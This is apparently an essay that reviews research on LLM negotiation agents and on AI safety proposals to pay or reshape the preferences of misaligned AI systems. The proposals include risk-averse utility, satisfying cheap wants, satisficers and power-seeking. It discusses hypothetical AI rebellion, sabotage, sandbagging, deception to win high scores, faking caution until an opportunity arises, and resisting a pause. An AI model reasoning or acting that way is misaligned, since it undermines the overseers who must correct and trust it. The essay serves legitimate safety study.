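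A supplier and a retailer had up to ten rounds to agree on a quantity and a total payment. Only the retailer knew whether demand would be high or low. The instructions gave both sides' discount factors, which set how much each lost by waiting. Retailers got 40% of the surplus when the supplier was much more patient and 71% when the retailer was much more patient. Theory predicts 13% and 91%, so the models' splits shifted in the predicted direction but stayed closer to even.

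Liang and Xu attribute 90% of the explained variation in shares to patience, but the factors in their analysis explained only about 15% of the total variation. Unlike an instruction to be aggressive, a discount factor is a number that an agent can use in its calculations. The other side also knew this number and could adjust its own demands.

The same study distinguishes skill at finding a good contract from willingness to press for a large share. When two copies of Qwen3-Max bargained, they realized 98.7% of the possible surplus, but the buyer got 91% of it. Qwen3-Max was more a soft seller than a tough buyer. Against GPT-5.2 or Gemini 3 Pro, it got about 60% of the surplus as a buyer but only 27% as a seller.

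These agents did not usually settle too early either. When each model bargained with itself, 98.9% of negotiations ended in agreement, after an average of 2.98 rounds, compared with 1.25 in theory. The strongest models took longest, at 3.25 rounds, and realized 98.9% of the surplus. The weakest took 2.75 rounds and realized 91.0%. Nearly two-thirds of the lost surplus was due to contracts that were profitable for both sides but had poor terms, such as the wrong quantity. Liang and Xu describe this as settling for good enough. It resembles the two business partners accepting an even split before they find the better trade, though the models may have miscalculated rather than chosen to stop.

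The extra rounds were worthwhile only if delay reduced the value of a deal very little. With delay discounted at the rates in the instructions, the agents kept just 66% of the surplus. A round between AI agents takes seconds, however, so the real loss from delay could be much lower.

### Pressing hard and walking away

When two language models bargain, a good result may reflect one side's skill or the other's weakness. *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead tested 13 models against a program with known rules. The program chose its prices and decided when to accept or leave, and a language model only put those decisions into words. Each tested model played the same 1,800 negotiations, and no deal was possible in a third of them.

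The table shows results from cases where a deal was possible, for some of the agents and for a simple rule that moves 30% of the remaining distance to its limit with each offer.

| Agent | Deals closed | Share of surplus in completed deals | Average share, counting failures as zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 95.1% | 72% | 69% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.3% | 70% | 69% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.2% | 67% | 66% |
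| GPT-5.5 | 99.2% | 61% | 61% |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 99.9% | 52% | 52% |
| 30% rule | 99.9% | 39% | 39% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 52.2% | 36% | 19% |

Most models closed nearly every deal, so softer bargaining could save very few. Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro, which compromised quickly, closed 0.6 percentage points more deals than Claude Opus 4.6 but won a much smaller share. GLM-5.1 won the largest share in the deals it closed but failed to close about 5% of its deals, which left it level with Opus 4.6 overall. GPT-4o-mini did worse than the simple rule on every measure in the table. Its low deal rate came from a lack of skill, since it got little in return for the deals it lost.

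An agent that bargains hard may still fail to walk away when it should. GLM-5.1 pressed hard when a deal was possible but sometimes breached its own limit when none was. Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro compromised quickly but kept to its limit. Zhang and colleagues found that each model's style stayed fairly stable against different kinds of opponent, so an owner could test how hard an agent bargains and whether it keeps to its limit before using it.

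Only one of the 13 models, Qwen3.6-Plus, ever completed a loss-making deal when no good one was possible, about once in 600 tries. Older models were less reliable under pressure from another model. In the 15,000 negotiations over consumer goods, when no profitable deal existed and the buyer was o3, GPT-4.1 accepted a loss in 11.5% of cases and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 9.5%. When o3 bargained with itself, it almost never accepted a loss. People sometimes accept bad deals because they dislike an impasse, but these models had explicit instructions never to take a loss.

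To walk away from a losing deal, an agent also has to recognize the loss. GPT-4o-mini never accepted a losing price against the program, where it only had to compare the price with its limit. In the supply-chain study, a buyer had to estimate its profit from uncertain demand, and 36% of GPT-4o-mini's negotiations with itself ended in a contract that lost money for one side. Across all nine models, most such contracts came from buyers that overestimated their revenue, and the strongest models signed none. Liang and Xu recommend an automatic profit check for weaker models, which would enforce a reservation value without making the agent bargain harder once an offer exceeds it.

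Friendly or threatening language can also affect how hard an agent bargains. All 13 models got less of the surplus when the program's messages contained honest clues about its attitude, although the clues should have helped. Zhang and colleagues found that warm messages led agents to concede too much. Claude Opus 4.7 did barely better when told exactly how likely each type of opponent was, but substantially better when told the opponent's actual limit, urgency and attitude. In the grocery experiment, knowing the other side's limit did not help, perhaps because that opponent was another language model whose extreme opening offers could move the price in its favor.

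The high deal rates of firm bargainers depend partly on forgiving opponents. The program in this test could leave only after several rounds, and only if the latest offer was worse for it than no deal. It did not leave over unfair offers, and it had no rigid aspiration above its limit. Language models may be forgiving too, since Liang and Xu cite a study by Kirshner and colleagues that found them more inclined to agree than people are. o3 lost few deals with other models by opening at three times the seller's limit, but it could lose more with people who walk away from offers they consider insulting.

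## Do limited wants make deals between people and AI systems cheaper?

The agents in these experiments bargained for human owners and were usually no worse off after an impasse than after a sale. AI safety researchers have also studied a case in which an AI system bargains with its developer on its own behalf. The system has ended up with a goal the developer didn't intend, and it could try to seize resources to pursue that goal. The attempt might fail, so the developer offers to pay the system to cooperate instead. The attempt is the system's outside option, and the smallest payment it would accept is its reservation value.

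Forethought gives the example of a system that wants to make paperclips. If it starts making them openly, the developer will modify it or shut it down, so it has little to lose by rebelling. A salary that it can spend on paperclips gives it a reason not to rebel.

### What cooperation costs

Suppose the system thinks a rebellion has a 50% chance of winning it everything and a 50% chance of leaving it with nothing. If it is risk-neutral, it will cooperate only if people offer it more than half of everything. That would leave people with less than half, and Forethought warns that a system with such a large share could soon seize the rest. Forethought also warns that the system might not believe a promise that big.

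Forethought therefore proposes training AI systems to have satiable preferences. In its main example, a system's utility from w dollars is 1 − e^(−αw), where α is 0.01 per dollar. A successful rebellion is then worth about 1 to the system, however much it could seize.

Let s be the chance of success as the system sees it, p its confidence that the developer will pay, and x the payment. A failed rebellion and a broken promise both leave it with nothing, which has a utility of 0. Rebelling is then worth s, and the system cooperates if

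p × (1 − e^(−αx)) > s

Solving for x gives the price of cooperation:

x > (1/α) × ln(p / (p − s))

With s at 50% and p at 51%, the fraction is 0.51/0.01, or 51. The price is 100 × ln(51), or $393.18, so an offer of $394 is enough. If the system is 90% sure of being paid, the fraction falls to 2.25 and the price to about $81.

A risk-neutral system compares p × x with s times everything, so it needs a share of at least s/p. The table compares the two systems when a rebellion has an even chance of success (s = 0.5).

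| Confidence in being paid | Price for the risk-neutral system | Price for the risk-averse system |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 98% of everything | $393 |
| 60% | 83% of everything | $179 |
| 90% | 56% of everything | $81 |
| 100% | 50% of everything | $69 |

These are one-off sums. If the system discounts future income by 10% a year, $394 equals a wage of about 10 cents a day. Copies of a system may not care about each other's income, so Forethought recommends paying each one separately. Paying a million copies this way would cost about $100,000 a day. Forethought also recommends paying many times the minimum, in case the developer has misjudged the system's trust, confidence or attitude to risk.

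The price is inversely proportional to α, so it is about $3.94 million, or roughly $1,000 a day, for a system 10,000 times less risk-averse. This system is almost risk-neutral about sums of $1,000, but a developer could still afford to pay it if its work were valuable enough.

Payment might also discourage a system from deliberately doing poor work. Suppose solving a safety problem would cut the system's chance of a successful rebellion from 50% to 49%. Forethought calculates that a risk-neutral system would want almost 2% of the universe in return for solving it, while the risk-averse one would do it for $1.99.

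### When payment fails

No payment is large enough if the system thinks rebellion is at least as likely to succeed as the developer is to pay. The price rises steeply as the two probabilities get close. If the system thinks the developer is 51% likely to pay, raising rebellion's chance of success from 50% to 50.9% raises the price from $393 to $623.

Forethought accepts that extremely powerful systems may be this confident. But less powerful systems will probably come first, and they would have to consider that an apparent opportunity might be a test, or that monitors might catch them. A developer could pay these earlier systems to reveal their goals or to do research that makes later systems safer.

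Making a system more risk-averse lowers the price of preventing rebellion but makes small, safe thefts more attractive. Suppose the system can cooperate for a 51% chance of $394 or steal $10 with a 99% chance of getting away with it. If its risk aversion, α, is 0.01, it cooperates, because cooperating has an expected utility of 0.50 and stealing has 0.09. If α is above about 0.07, it steals the $10.

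Even the system with α at 0.01 would steal if it could take more than about $70 at the same odds. Raising its pay hardly helps, because $394 is worth almost as much to it as any larger sum. Even an unlimited salary would deter thefts only up to about $72 with 51% trust, while a generous salary would deter thefts up to about $240 with 90% trust. Past a few hundred dollars, a developer gains much more by making its promise more believable than by promising more money.

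### Wants that are already cheap

Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* (March 2026) makes a related proposal that doesn't depend on training a system to want less. Some unintended preferences may already be easy to satisfy. For example, a system might want a high score for its work, and a developer can award the score without changing the model that people use. Redwood Research recommends satisfying such preferences as long as this doesn't make the system much less useful or more ambitious, and the developer doesn't catch it acting dangerously.

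It compares these wants to hunger. Almost anyone would steal if that were the only way to eat, so stable societies give people an honest way to get food. A system that can get a high score only by hiding mistakes has a similar reason to deceive its developer.

To find out how much payment is enough, the developer takes a typical task and sets a neutral outcome for getting caught, such as no pay. The developer then offers the system a choice between a guaranteed payment and a gamble. The gamble has a 99% chance of giving the system the outcome it most wants among those the developer can easily provide, and a 1% chance of the neutral outcome. The developer adjusts the guaranteed payment until the system is roughly indifferent, then repeats the test on other tasks. Once the system is in use, the developer gives it this payment whenever it appears to cooperate, perhaps with a bonus for good work.

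For example, if the best outcome on offer is $1,000, the system with α at 0.01 would be indifferent at about $460, whereas a risk-neutral one would require $990. After receiving the satisfying payment, a system with only cheap wants has a reason to rebel only if its chance of success exceeds 0.99 times its confidence that the payments will continue. If that confidence is 90%, the chance of success must be above about 89%.

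The procedure works only if the developer's offers are honest, because a system that expects a trick has no reason to reveal what it wants. The system must also want something the developer can provide separately for each task. If it wants its weights stored permanently, the developer can't test many different offers, because it will either store them or not.

When Redwood Research tried the procedure on Claude 4.6 Opus, the model generally denied having preferences. In one of two attempts, it reluctantly chose a $50 donation to the charity GiveDirectly, plus $5 more for completing the task, and the author donated the $55. In the other, it refused to choose. The model may have had no preferences, but a summary of its reasoning included a denial that it was secretly a "reward-seeker", which suggests that it saw having preferences as something to avoid. Redwood Research thinks the biggest obstacle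 to the proposal at present is finding out what AI systems want.

A satisfied system might also put in less effort, which is one reason for the bonus. But a system that badly wants a high score may do work that only looks good. Redwood Research compares such a system to a hungry dog, which obeys a trainer who controls the food but is less helpful when the trainer can't see it or when it finds food elsewhere. Much safety research is hard for people to check, so a satisfied system might do it better, if it also wants to help.

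The more serious worry is that once a system's small wants are satisfied, its larger ones will drive its behavior. In Redwood Research's example, 90% of a system's motivation takes little to satisfy and 10% is an ambition to take power. Once the developer has satisfied the 90%, nearly everything the system still wants comes from the ambition. It would still be more careful than a purely ambitious system, because it would lose the payments if caught. Redwood Research concludes that this worry could be a decisive reason not to satisfy the small wants in some cases, but that in others the benefit of better safety research might justify the risk.

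### Is there room for a deal?

The bargaining zone can be small even when the system's reservation value is low, because the developer also has to gain enough from the deal. A developer that can fully control a system has little reason to pay it. If capabilities then improve suddenly, the next system may be too sure of success to accept any payment. Deals could therefore be both useful and possible for only a short period.

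The system might also want something the other party can't give. An outside research group can't promise that a company will keep a model running, and a company can't commit a government or future generations. Forethought's small payments avoid much of this problem, since a company can pay a few cents a day on its own authority. But if a want costs almost nothing to satisfy, it may be wrong to withhold it, and a developer that satisfies it unconditionally can no longer offer it in exchange.

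Distrust can prevent a deal by lowering what the developer will pay and raising the minimum the AI system will accept. Suppose a system offers to reveal past sabotage, which would end its 50% chance of a successful rebellion. An honest report is worth $1,000 to the developer, who can't check it and thinks it has a 30% chance of being honest, so the developer will pay up to $300. If the system has 51% trust that the developer will pay, it would need more than $393, so they can't agree. At 90% trust it would need only $81, so they could. They could also agree if the developer could check the report immediately and pay only if it was honest, because the developer would then pay up to $1,000.

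A system has several reasons to doubt a developer's promise. The developer controls almost everything the system sees, other people may have made it fake offers, and large changes in society might keep the developer from honoring a promise to pay in ten years. The developer also has less reason to pay once the system has revealed its goals, which is a commitment problem of the kind Fearon described.

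Forethought's main reply is that developers should actually pay AI systems, both during training and afterwards. Capable systems would probably notice whether they did, and small payments let developers afford a long record of keeping promises. Companies could also adopt honesty policies, reserve a channel for genuine offers, or set up a charitable trust with a legal duty to meet reasonable requests. A stronger option is to give AI systems the legal right to own property and enforce contracts. None of this helps with a system that is still more confident of success than of payment, but it would raise the level of confidence in success at which deals fail.

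A system that is cheap for its developer to pay may also be cheap for an outsider to bribe. Forethought argues that risk aversion helps prevent this if the system trusts its developer more than the outsider. With α at 0.01, a system that is 51% sure of getting $394 from its developer would turn down an outsider's offer of a 50% chance of the whole universe. A risk-neutral system would take the outsider's offer, even though the outsider might be the developer running a test.

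Payments to AI systems might also help them fund a rebellion. Forethought thinks this risk is small, since the sums are tiny compared with the power the systems may have anyway. It compares the developer to a dictator who gives his generals expensive wine, which does little to help them stage a coup but might make them less inclined to try.

Deals may also be less useful as a warning, because a failed rebellion would probably alarm governments more than a confession that a company had paid for. But a deal can provide evidence without the risk that a rebellion succeeds.

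### Does caution carry over to high stakes?

Forethought's plan depends on AI systems staying risk-averse when they have a chance to seize far more than anyone could safely offer them in training. Most recent models don't start out risk-averse. Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, asked models to choose between an even chance of 20 tokens and a sure amount. The researchers estimated from these choices that the gamble was worth 7.57 tokens to GPT-4.1, 9.29 to GPT-5.1 and 9.49 to GPT-5.6. They count 9.49 as perfectly risk-neutral.

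However, the stakes in this test are too small to rule out the attitude Forethought wants. If a token is worth a dollar, a system with α at 0.01 would value the gamble at $9.50. The difference is clear at higher stakes, where a risk-neutral system would value an even chance of $1,000 at $500 and this one would value it at only about $69.

Claude Opus 5 was more risk-averse than the other leading models but less consistent. Its valuation of the gamble changed by 1.46 tokens depending on whether the sure amounts appeared together or separately, while the valuations from GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.6 didn't change. Claude Opus 5.5 was even more cautious and often refused to choose. A developer would need to offer a larger margin to a system if the amount it will accept depends on how the offer is worded.

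In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* (July 2026), Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues tested whether training on small gambles affects choices about enormous ones. In each test question, a risk-averse system with α at 0.01 would choose the option called "Cooperate", while the riskier "Rebel" option has a higher average payoff. In a medium-stakes example, Cooperate offers an 86% chance of gaining $28,000 and Rebel a 78% chance of gaining $890,000. Both otherwise lose $70,000. The risk-averse system picks Cooperate because it is less likely to bring the loss.

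Before training, Qwen3-8B chose to cooperate in about 2% of the questions with astronomical stakes. The table shows how often it did so after each kind of low-stakes training or adjustment.

| Method | Cooperated at astronomical stakes |
|---|---|
| Imitating worked answers | about 70% |
| Imitating worked answers, including some questions with tied options | about 70% |
| Learning from pairs of better and worse answers | 52% |
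| Adjusting the model's internal activity as it answers | 39% |

The learned caution carried over at least partly across 98 orders of magnitude, and the researchers found similar effects in four other models. But they concluded that the caution was not yet consistent enough to be a reliable failsafe. If each choice were independent, a system that cooperated 70% of the time would have less than a 3% chance of cooperating ten times in a row.

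Two months later, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, tried to make caution part of a model's character. They wrote descriptions of a risk-averse agent, with statements such as "I am content with enough". One copy of the model had a description in its prompt, and they trained another copy to respond the same way without it. The training used 960 open-ended situations, such as deciding whether to leave a secure job for higher pay, and none resembled the test questions.

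The next table shows average cooperation at medium, high and astronomical stakes. The trained result for each model is the best of twelve descriptions.

| Model | Before training | After training | With the description in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 44.3% | 53.7% | 84.6% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 9.7% | 85.6% | 87.3% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 18.7% | 39.3% | 85.8% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 13.8% | 90.5% | 87.8% |

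All four models could behave as described when given the description, but only the Gemma models learned the behavior well. Gemma-4-31B's cooperation rate also varied with the wording, from 45% to 90.5% across the twelve descriptions, and statements about what the agent is like worked better than rules about what to do.

Dhoot and colleagues also repeated the earlier training methods on these models. Imitating worked answers, one of the two best methods on Qwen3-8B, left cooperation almost unchanged at 19% on Qwen3.8-27B. On Gemma-4-31B, adding questions with tied options raised cooperation to 89%. A developer therefore can't assume a method that works on one model will work on another.

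Some of the trained models became too cautious. A separate set of questions tested whether they would still accept a good bet that an overly risk-averse agent would refuse. The best Gemma-4-31B student chose correctly 61.5% of the time, down from 82% before training. This kind of error would lead an agent to prefer a small, safe theft to a larger but less certain salary. Training the same model with tied options avoided the error, and it chose correctly 98.5% of the time.

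All these questions describe hypothetical choices, usually with the probabilities stated. Forethought warns that a system might be cautious at a roulette table but not when it considers rebelling, where it has to estimate the odds itself. Forethought proposes paying systems real money throughout their ordinary training, with the payments set so that the choices a risk-averse agent would make also earn the most reward. Trainers wouldn't need to know the system's estimates of the odds. But a system that already had large ambitions could still fake caution until it saw a real opportunity. Forethought hopes to prevent this by teaching risk aversion early, and cites an experiment in which GPT-4o learned to make risk-averse choices from only 32 examples.

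Character training also made all four models prefer immediate rewards more strongly, which could make some deals more expensive. Forethought suggests delaying payment for safety research until people can judge its quality. For a system that discounts the future by 10% a year, waiting five years raises the price from $394 to about $633. If training raised that discount rate to 50%, the price would be about $3,000.

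## Would a satisficing agent stay one?

Even if training gives an AI system modest goals, a capable system may later be able to rewrite its own code, design a successor or hire another agent to act for it. Any of these could bring a maximizer into a bargain that began with a satisficer.

Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, argued that a satisficer has no reason to avoid this. Armstrong's satisficer is content once its expected utility reaches a threshold. If it wants 9 paperclips, it can stop when it is 90% sure of having made ten. A maximizer with the same utility function always picks the action with the highest expected utility, while a satisficer sometimes picks a worse one. In general, therefore,

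expected utility with a maximizer in charge ≥ expected utility with a satisficer in charge

A maximizer can reach any threshold that a satisficer could reach. If the satisficer's own plan is complicated and rewriting itself as a maximizer is simple, rewriting is the easier way to get a satisfactory result. Armstrong concluded that we should assume satisficers are as likely to be dangerous as maximizers, unless they have extremely well-programmed rules against rewriting themselves this way.

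The inequality shows only that the satisficer would accept the change. It might also accept staying as it is, and then the outcome depends on how it chooses between acceptable options. A commenter gave an example where it has to change to meet its target. Sally, who wants an expected 9 paperclips, enters a game show that starts with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, she can take 9 or turn them down and get 10. As a satisficer she would take the 9, so she expects only 8.5. She therefore rewrites herself as a maximizer, which would take the 10 and raise her expected total to 9.

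Sally could avoid this by committing in advance to a whole plan that includes refusing the 9. But she would then act like a maximizer in this game anyway.

Other commenters wanted to put the threshold inside the utility function. An agent whose utility stops rising at 9 paperclips gains nothing by becoming a paperclip maximizer, and an agent that wants between 8 and 11 would lose utility by doing so. Armstrong replied that such agents are already maximizers, with bounded utility functions. This is partly a dispute about words, but wanting a range gives the agent a reason to stay restrained, which wanting only a minimum does not.

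Armstrong also considered a rule that the agent must never let its expected utility fall below the threshold. The agent could satisfy this rule by blinding itself so that it never received bad news. A negotiator under the same rule might stop reading the other side's messages as soon as a deal looked likely.

### When maximizers lose deals

Armstrong allowed for one exception, where other agents penalize an agent specifically for being a maximizer. This exception matters a lot in bargaining because people choose whom to deal with partly by how much they expect to have left afterwards.

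Suppose a buyer and a seller can share a surplus of 100, but the buyer first has to pay for travel and an inspection. This cost is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 80, and the buyer can't get it back. Once the buyer has arrived, a maximizing seller can get 70 of the surplus, while a seller content with 40 takes only 40. Buyers come if they expect to get more than the trip costs.

| Seller | Buyers who come | Seller's average gain |
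|---|---|---|
| Known maximizer, takes 70 | 37.5% | 26.3 |
| Known satisficer, takes 40 | 75% | 30.0 |
| Known satisficer, takes 50 | 62.5% | 31.3 |
| Maximizer that passes for a satisficer content with 40 | 75% | 52.5 |

If the satisficer content with 40 per deal also needs an average gain of 28 per potential buyer, it meets that target if it stays a satisficer but not if it openly becomes a maximizer. This reverses Armstrong's inequality. A known maximizer would even gain by turning itself into a satisficer content with 50, if it had no other way to convince buyers that it would leave them half.

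The last row shows the weakness of this protection. If each buyer has a probability d of noticing that the seller has secretly become a maximizer, the seller's average gain is 52.5 − 26.25d, so the change is unprofitable only if buyers notice more than about 86% of the time. The satisficer doesn't need the extra money, but its minimum of 28 gives it no reason to refuse it.

Repeated dealing can also protect buyers. If they compare deals, a far-sighted maximizer may take only 50 so that they keep buying. Its restraint lasts only while future sales are worth more than the extra 20 it could take today.

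### Successors and spare options

A quantilizer, which picks at random from the best fraction q of ordinary actions, has no special reason to build successors that do the same. It ranks actions by a utility function that usually doesn't measure how a successor makes decisions. If the function measures only money, creating a successor that maximizes money will tend to rank above creating another quantilizer.

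Suppose ordinary negotiators hand 2% of their deals to software that presses for the highest price, and handing over a deal always ranks in the top 10% of their choices. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 would then hand over 20% of its deals. Over ten deals, the chance that it hands over at least one is 89%, compared with 18% for the ordinary negotiators. If the software keeps control afterwards, the quantilizer does no more bargaining after the first handover.

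A satisficer might also seek power without changing its design. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, use an example from the video game Pac-Man. If Pac-Man goes left, a ghost kills him, and if he goes right, he can reach a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign utilities of 10, 5 and 0 to these three outcomes. A maximizer chooses death in two of them and survival in the other four, because survival leaves more outcomes to choose from. Turner and Tadepalli use "seeking power" to mean keeping options open in this way.

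Turner's summary of the work, *Parametrically retargetable decision-makers tend to seek power*, lists satisficers among the designs the result covers. These satisficers pick at random from the outcomes that reach a threshold. With a threshold of 5, such an agent accepts two of the three outcomes in each case. Averaged over the six cases, it still chooses death only a third of the time, the same rate as a maximizer.

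The result depends on this definition of a satisficer. Suppose a seller can sign an exclusive contract with one buyer now or stay free to choose between two others later. Turner's satisficer, choosing among the three buyers, signs the exclusive contract a third of the time on average. Simon's satisficer takes the first acceptable option it finds. If it considers the exclusive contract first, it signs in four of the six cases, because in those the contract is worth at least 5.

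Turner and Tadepalli's theorem describes a tendency across possible utility functions, including many that no designer would choose, so it can't predict what a particular satisficer will do. It also requires that an agent's choices change in the right way when the utilities of outcomes are swapped, which excludes an agent that always takes the same action. Turner's list of qualifying agents includes quantilizers only if their base distribution is uniform, which leaves out those that imitate ordinary negotiators.

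*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) argues that such theorems do not establish that agents will pursue power to a catastrophic degree. Money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank for it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. Similarly, an agent might keep a second buyer in reserve without trying to seize the market. This argument is less reassuring about an agent that wants only money, since it has no other values to restrain it.

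### Sending a tougher representative

A satisficer can use a maximizer to bargain for it without becoming one itself. A commenter on Armstrong's post warned that a simple way to satisfice is often to build a maximizing "minion", which may keep maximizing after its maker is satisfied. A tough representative can also get its principal a better deal by changing what the other side can hope to get.

Suppose two agents are dividing 100 and each is content with 40. If they bargain for themselves, they split the leftover 20 and get 50 each. Either could instead appoint a representative with binding orders to demand 60 and accept nothing less. The table gives the first agent's payoff, then the second's.

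| | Second bargains for itself | Second appoints a representative |
|---|---|---|
| First bargains for itself | 50 and 50 | 40 and 60 |
| First appoints a representative | 60 and 40 | 0 and 0 |

If the other side appoints a representative with probability p, appointing one yields 60(1 − p) on average and bargaining in person yields 50 − 10p. Appointing is therefore better only if p is below 20%. When neither side can see the other's choice, two maximizing principals can settle into a pattern where each appoints a representative 20% of the time. Each then averages 48, compared with 50 if neither ever appointed one, and 4% of their deals fail.

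If the orders are visible, appointing first is an advantage. The other side can then get 40 by giving in or nothing by sending a tough representative of its own. But this works only if the principal can't change the orders. Otherwise, the other side can refuse the demand for 60 and wait for the principal to back down, because it knows the principal is content with 40.

A satisficer that wants to be as sure as possible of getting 40 should bargain for itself, since it gets at least 40 whatever the other side does. One that requires only an average of 40 could appoint a representative whenever p is at most one-third. It has no reason to prefer a representative, but it might appoint one because a tough negotiator is easier to hire than a modest one.

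Owners may prefer tough agents to satisficing ones. Suppose they choose between modest agents, which will accept 40, and tough agents, which demand 60, and all the agents meet at random. If owners compare average gains, including failed deals, they stop switching once 20% of the agents are tough. When half are tough, a quarter of all bargains fail, and the tough agents average 30 while the modest ones average 45. If owners count only completed deals, the same tough agents average 60 and the modest ones still average 45. Tough agents look better by this measure whatever the mix, so owners keep switching until every agent is tough and every bargain fails.

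This pressure may build slowly if owners can't judge how well their agents perform, as in Anthropic's Project Deal. A company that compares thousands of deals would be more likely to notice how well its agents perform.

### Aiming for a range

An agent has a reason to stay restrained if getting too much also counts as failure. SatisfIA, a research project led by Jobst Heitzig, designs agents whose goals are ranges. For example, a system that manages the climate might have to keep warming between zero and two degrees without reducing global GDP.

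In the project's simplest version, described in *Aspiration-based non-maximizing AI agent designs*, the agent tries to make its expected total equal a target. A satisficer that treats the same number as a minimum "would thus still be happy to maximize". Armstrong's argument does not apply to an agent with an exact target, because whenever a higher total is possible, becoming a maximizer would make the agent miss its target.

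The agent calculates the lowest and highest average totals that each action still allows. It picks one action at or below the target and one at or above it, then randomizes between them so that the average equals the target. After seeing what happens, it adjusts the target for the next step. Suppose a seller wants an average of 50 and can accept 47 now or hold an auction that brings 56 on average. It accepts the 47 with probability two-thirds and otherwise holds the auction.

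An agent can hit a target on average by randomizing between extremes. The seller could also average 50 by tossing a coin between prices of 40 and 60. In the project's example, an agent told to restore the pre-industrial climate might randomize between causing an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect. The design therefore favors intermediate actions. Many plans meet the target, so the agent can also choose among them by how safe they are.

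*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) extends the method to several quantities at once, such as buying ten pieces of fruit for at most one euro each. The paper proves that the average results stay within the required range if the goal is achievable and the agent's model of the world is correct. An agent that starts with only a minimum can become less like a maximizer over time, because the upper end of its range may fall as it acts. This is the opposite of the change Armstrong predicted, though it happens because the agent updates its range by a fixed rule that the designers set.

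Jacobs, Heitzig and colleagues (2024), in *[Aspiration-based designs] 1. Informal introduction*, assume that designers must hard-code the decision rule rather than let it emerge from training. This assumption excludes agents that consist of a single large neural network, and so would exclude a language model that decides for itself what to offer. Jacobs and colleagues also acknowledge that an agent might "outsource" maximization to others, but leave this problem outside the project's scope.

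The earlier example shows why outsourcing is a problem. Suppose an agent wants an average of between 40 and 50. A representative that always gets 60 would exceed that range, but one that gets 60 three-quarters of the time and otherwise causes an impasse would average 45, which is within it. To rule out the second representative, the agent would also need to limit how much the results vary. Dima and colleagues suggest a preference for low-variance actions, but as an optional criterion.

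The proofs concern a single agent in a world with known probabilities, not one whose opponent adapts to it. Two agents that each want between 40 and 50 out of 100 can both be satisfied, but two that each want exactly 60 cannot. There is more research on groups of agents with simpler aspirations. *Aspiration-based Perturbed Learning Automata in Games with Noisy Utility Measurements. Part A* lists several learning rules that lead groups to Nash equilibria or efficient outcomes. Pradelski and Tarbush take it as given how easily each player is satisfied, so their theory doesn't cover a player that would gain by becoming harder to satisfy.

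A related proposal, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), would have AI systems try to increase human power without fully maximizing it. The paper calls for tests in large environments with several agents and real people, and warns that such a system might sometimes refuse to let people pause it.

### Would a risk-averse agent reason its way out?

Forethought's risk-averse system would pass up an even chance of the whole universe for a slightly better chance of $394. Forethought argues that a clever system would have no reason to abandon this odd preference. The preference satisfies the standard axioms of expected utility, so nobody can exploit it through a series of trades that guarantees a loss.

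Another argument against risk aversion is that favorable gambles become safer when an agent takes many of them. Suppose a gamble has an even chance of winning $200 or losing $100. A hundred independent gambles like this gain $5,000 on average and have less than a 0.1% chance of an overall loss. Many risk-averse agents would refuse one but accept a hundred, which might teach them to act as if they were risk-neutral.

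Forethought's system refuses both the single gamble and the series of a hundred. With α at 0.01, one gamble is as bad for it as losing about $36, and a hundred are as bad as losing about $3,550. Repetition doesn't help because the system gives so much weight to the rare outcomes with heavy losses. The same holds if a hundred copies each face one gamble and care about their combined winnings. This form of risk aversion, which economists call constant absolute risk aversion, therefore gives neither one system nor many copies a reason to switch to risk-neutral choices.

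Real systems can only approximate these preferences, and their mistakes might leave them open to exploitation. Forethought replies that the mistakes would come from limited computing power, which a system can't fix by changing its preferences.

Even if these preferences are stable, an agent that has them may not bargain with restraint. In the example of the two representatives, a risk-neutral agent appoints a representative if the chance that the other side does the same is below 20%, and an agent with α at 0.02 does so if the chance is below about 11%. The second agent may also want a representative less cautious than itself, since caution can shrink a bargainer's share. So an agent could keep its own preferences and still send someone with different ones to bargain.
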